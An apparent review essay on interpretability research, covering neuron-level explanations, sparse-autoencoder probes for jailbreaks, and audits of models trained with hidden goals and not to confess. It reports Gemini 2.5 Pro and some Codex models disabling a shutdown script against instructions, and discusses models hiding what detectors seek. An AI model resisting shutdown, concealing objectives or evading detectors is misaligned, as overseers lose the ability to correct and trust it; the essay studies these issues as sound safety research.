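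A researcher can know what makes a neuron active without knowing what it contributes to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that makes the word "John" more likely, both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. An automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention "John". The neuron looks like a mixture if judged by its inputs, but its output is simple. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

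### What the neurons do together

Suppose a spam filter has three neurons with perfect labels: "mentions an invoice", "comes from a known supplier" and "links to an unfamiliar site". Each can be on or off, which gives eight combinations. The later layers could treat each combination as spam or as ordinary mail, so 256 rules fit the same three labels. An engineer who knows only the labels can't predict how the filter will classify an invoice from a known supplier that links to an unfamiliar site. She also has to know how the later layers combine the three signals.

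Critics of Cammarata's essay mostly raise this kind of objection. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that Christopher Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. ARC's Jacob Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata accepts that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

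Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they measure different things. Hilton's figure is a rough judgement of how much of a model's computation people can explain, while Cammarata's is the share of neurons with one main job. ARC's network with 432 weights shows how much the two measures can differ, since good descriptions of some of its neurons have not yet led to a good estimate of how often the network is right.

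The number of neurons that act together also grows with model size. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied Goodfire's limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The number also rose in the three other families of dense models, though by much less in some (by a factor of 1.4 in IBM's Granite). Goodfire's own figure, that its method kept 7.8% of the model's active neurons, excluded one expert that processes every token and that its researchers had left untouched. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the share kept was about 18%, although 12% would have been enough if all the active neurons had been ranked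 together.

Preserving all of the model's next-token predictions takes 286,000 neurons, but the circuit for a single behaviour may need far fewer. These figures still show that labelling every neuron correctly would be only the start of explaining a large model.

Some researchers have begun to study combinations. At Goodfire, Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and how later ones use its output. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap studied how models recall facts and found that researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could read what each contributed. This is encouraging, but recalling a fact may be one of the easier cases because many neurons can add support for the same answer, whereas in the spam filter one signal may reverse the effect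 of another.

Descriptions based on ordinary text may also fail on unusual inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that researchers wanted interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Hendrycks and Hiscott mention a 2021 case in which researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, but the pattern disappeared on a different dataset. Goodfire's specially written texts show that its descriptions can hold beyond the data that suggested them, at least for one neuron at a time. A more demanding test would use the descriptions and connections of many neurons to predict how a model will respond to an untried combination of features, and then check the prediction.

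## Is partial understanding enough?

Nobody can fully explain a large language model, so people who want to make one safer have to work with partial explanations. In December 2025, researchers publicly disagreed about whether to accept partial explanations or keep working towards complete ones.

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and had adopted an approach it calls *pragmatic interpretability*. It now chooses problems it thinks matter for the safety of advanced AI, tries the simplest methods first, and judges its work by measurable results. A few days later Leo Gao of OpenAI, speaking for himself, argued that researchers should still try to understand networks fully.

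### Why Google DeepMind changed course

The team still sees some use in reverse-engineering, but thinks it should be one approach among several. It cited obstacles that years of work hadn't removed, such as self-repair and the errors of sparse autoencoders. Newer models add another obstacle. They reason at length and use outside tools, so a single run of the network is only a small part of what they do.

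The team's view of networks also makes partial understanding look sufficient. It thinks a network has some clear structure that accounts for the main factors in its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Researchers have made progress on the clear structure and little on the rest, which the team is willing to leave unexplained or merely limit in its effects. This is reasonable if dangerous behaviour comes from the clear structure, but the plan could miss dangerous behaviour that comes from a rule of thumb that applies to one input in a million.

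Sometimes a team needs very little understanding of a model to change its behaviour. In one test, researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when they had asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. The researchers didn't need to look at its activations to stop this. When they added to the prompt that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

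### Choosing a task

The models that worry the team most don't exist yet, so it can't test its methods on them. It uses *proxy tasks* instead, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a real goal. A project might choose one like this:

1. Decide how the work could help, for example by catching an AI system that secretly works against its developers.
2. Pick a goal that would bring this closer, such as identifying hidden goals in powerful future systems. The team calls this a *North Star*.
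3. Find a task that tracks the goal, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a current model.

The team asks whether success at the task would make it more confident of progress towards the goal. If not, it looks for another task. Researchers may also start from curiosity, but the team advises them to stop after a set period, ideally about two weeks, and look for a task that confirms what they think they have found. The task can be as simple as making a correct prediction. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls its refusals, ablating that direction should make the model answer harmful requests.

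A proxy task can mislead researchers who try too hard to do well on it. Suppose every dishonest answer in a test comes with a written admission such as "I should lie now". A lie detector that only recognises admissions would get a perfect score but miss any model that lies without saying so. The team recommends checking regularly for such flaws. Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, broadly supports the new approach but points out that the team doesn't fully explain how to tell when a task has stopped tracking the goal. That is hard to tell when the goal concerns future models, because nobody can yet compare success at the task with success at the goal.

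Tasks can test understanding as well as control. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. Identifying a model's objective is more demanding than changing its behaviour. But Google DeepMind notes that the teams had a dataset containing some of the obviously suspicious documents used to train the model, so some of their solutions amounted to a clever document search. Someone auditing a real model might have no such documents.

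### Sparse autoencoders put to work

The team decided it needed proxy tasks partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 working on autoencoders and found designs that reproduced activations more accurately with the same number of active features. But it couldn't tell how useful the improvement was, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for any particular use. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says he didn't learn much in the first half of 2024.

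In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the same team published a more practical test. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests from the activations of a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights. Some requests included a *jailbreak*, text designed to get past a model's refusals. The researchers expected probes limited to a few autoencoder features to handle new kinds of request better than ordinary probes, which can use every activation and so have more chances to learn coincidences. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with new jailbreaks.

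They scored each probe by how often it rated a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5. The results went against their prediction:

- The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of request and about 0.999 on new ones.
- Probes that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples.
- Probes that used about 20 features did nearly perfectly on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on new ones.
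- Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The autoencoders had also lost relevant information, though the loss was hardly noticeable in tests on familiar kinds of request. When the researchers trained a probe on reconstructed activations instead of the originals, its score fell by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of request and by 0.048 on new ones (0.039 after the extra training).

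The autoencoders did help expose a flaw in the data. A feature for question marks separated harmless requests from harmful ones very well, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar differences before the main test, which probably improved the ordinary probe too. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods could find such flaws about as well, and that adding autoencoders to a set of other methods did not consistently improve results.

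Smith and colleagues warn against concluding much from one task. Harmful intent may not consist of a few simple concepts, or the autoencoders may have missed the relevant ones. The team reduced its work on autoencoders because other groups had also found disappointing results, including in steering.

Nanda still considers autoencoders good for suggesting hypotheses that researchers didn't expect. For example, researchers studying why models make things up came across features that seemed to show whether a model recognised a person or thing. Steering with these features made the model invent answers instead of saying it didn't know, or claim not to know things it could otherwise answer correctly. But Nanda says simpler methods work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

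*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* draws the broader lesson that without measurable improvement on a useful task, it isn't clear whether researchers understand models any better. This claim is too strong. Reconstruction error was a poor guide to the usefulness of autoencoders, but a useful task isn't the only other way to test understanding. ARC's account of its ten-weight network has no practical use, yet it correctly predicts where the network will make mistakes.

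### The case for going further

Gao agrees that researchers need regular feedback, but argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that they can get it while aiming for full understanding. He compares partial methods to debugging a program with print statements. Each run reveals a little, and the programmer can easily form the wrong picture. A debugger lets her inspect the program while it runs, and may immediately show her that several of her assumptions were false. Gao thinks the difference between partial and full understanding matters most when different explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for instance when a scheming model would act the same as one that isn't scheming.

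His other argument is that future systems will probably look very different from current ones. People who know why a safety method works have a better idea of which changes would break it. Someone without that knowledge is like a programmer who switches settings on and off until a program runs, and doesn't know when it will fail again.

Gao thinks researchers can make progress without a final definition of understanding, just as developers have made AI much more capable without agreeing on what general intelligence is. He proposes measuring whether a network still works when researchers replace its features' activations with values simulated from descriptions of those features, and whether circuits pass causal scrubbing. He hopes such measures will lead to a fully explained equivalent of GPT-1, whose recurring patterns would help researchers explain a larger model. His team's weight-sparse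 transformers are a step in this direction.

A reader commenting on Gao's essay added that if developers train a model to satisfy a detector, the model may learn to hide whatever the detector is meant to find. The reader expects full understanding to be more useful in the long run, because developers could correct the cause of a problem instead of its symptoms. This is plausible, but nobody yet understands a large model well enough to try it.

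*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) defends research with no practical aim. In 1609, Galileo impressed the Venetian Senate by using a telescope to spot distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no obvious use, and discovered moons around Jupiter. But one famous success can't show how often curiosity leads to discoveries. Google DeepMind's team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries and wants part of the field to continue it, but thinks too many researchers already prefer such work.

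*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical essay from May 2026, recommends that researchers commit either to understanding or to results, and criticizes research that falls between the two. Studying a model's activations takes more effort than prompting it. If people judge such studies only by whether they beat prompting on some task, they will continue the projects that do and drop the others, whether or not anyone learned how the model works.

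That warning about incentives is fair, and the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how the problem could arise, since Anthropic was unsure of the mechanism behind the most effective steering vector. But researchers don't have to choose between the two aims. A task can reward understanding directly if it requires researchers to predict something new and they can't do just as well by guessing or using simpler methods.

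### Do the results carry over?

In 2026, several groups tested how far success on such tasks extends. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained it further not to confess. An AI investigator chatted with each version, sometimes with an extra tool, and made ten guesses about the behaviour.

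With chat alone, a correct answer was among the ten guesses in 35.5% of runs. The most helpful tool raised this to 58.0% without using activations. It used another language model to write many opening passages, which the model under study continued as plain text.

Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. On models with stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered the rate by between three and four percentage points. The researchers had refined the tools using only models with the weaker training, which may partly explain the difference. Someone who had seen only the results for those models would have expected the tools to help with the others too.

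A tool's success on models trained in one way is a poor guide to its success on models trained in another, even when the behaviour is equally strong. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also trained new models to imitate the outputs of the first ones. Activation oracles led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models but only 16.3% in the imitators. The models had only about a billion weights, so the exact figures may not apply to larger ones.

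In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested prediction instead. They trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by hidden rules that used up to four of ten listed facts. A language model then had to predict each model's decisions from ten examples. When the models had been trained to explain their rules accurately, asking them worked at least as well as any method that examined their internals. Without this comparison, a test might credit a tool for information that researchers could have got by asking the model.

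When the models gave no explanation or a false one, methods that measure how sensitive a decision is to each fact improved accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help. Their outputs seemed to reflect mostly the facts the model had read rather than those that determined its decision.

The most direct test of whether these tools carry over to behaviour that nobody had planted is *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers looked for surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Gemma 3 was explaining code in which randomNum(10, 2) adds 2 to a random whole number from 0 to 9, giving a result between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the two inputs from "max" and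 "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

Claude Opus 4.8 then read each conversation and predicted whether a proposed edit would substantially change the behaviour. Half the edits did, and the rest had little or no effect. The researchers compared its predictions with and without three tools that had all helped in audits of planted behaviour: activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. Across 1,294 predictions about Gemma and several settings, the tools made no detectable difference, changing the score by between −0.012 and +0.004 on the scale used for the probes.

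Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviour is easier to find because it often appears in the activations as something out of place, such as a secret word that is nowhere in the conversation. The causes of ordinary behaviour are usually in the prompt. The tools' output generally mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. Among edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated a causal link between the two in only 0.6% of cases.

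The researchers also question how much the tools help people think of hypotheses. They gave older Claude models descriptions of four behaviours that natural language autoencoders had helped explain, including the Russian answers to English messages, but left out the causes. For each behaviour, the models named the reported cause within three guesses at least 60% of the time. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Still, the result suggests that deciding between explanations is often harder than thinking of one.

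This test is also a proxy, since anyone with access to the model could try the edit instead of predicting its effect. The researchers didn't let the tools change activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment. The result is most worrying for questions that are harder to check, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested.

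### Would fuller understanding carry over better?

Google DeepMind's team expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current language models. If so, success with a wide range of current models is some reason for optimism about those systems. But findings don't always carry over, even between current models. After the team explained why Gemini resisted shutdown, the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally still disabled the shutdown script, even with the clearer prompt. The DeepMind team guessed that models specialised for coding may treat the script as a puzzle, but couldn't investigate because the models are closed. The team's explanation may well have been right about Gemini without justifying a prediction about Codex.

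More detailed explanations don't automatically transfer either, because similar networks can use different methods, as the clock and pizza networks do. Gao's team found more encouraging evidence when one mistake they predicted from a sparse model's circuit also occurred in ordinary models. But those models were small, and nobody knows whether explanations like this will hold for much larger ones.

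Gao's comparison with a debugger is a better argument for building good tools than for expecting explanations of today's models to hold for future ones. A debugger works on new programs, but what a programmer learns from it about one program may be false of the next. Google DeepMind's team similarly says of its own work that most findings about models unlike future ones are valuable mainly as evidence of which methods work.

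Both approaches therefore need reasons beyond a high success rate to expect a method to work on a new model. Knowing why the method works helps, as Gao says. For example, someone who knew only the success rate of the tools that found planted behaviour would have expected them to help with ordinary behaviour too. In February 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues warned that narrow training changes a small, easily read part of a model, so behaviour that developed more gradually might be harder to find. The results of Karvonen and colleagues in August fit that warning. Giving the warning required finding out what the tools were detecting, but not reverse-engineering a whole model.
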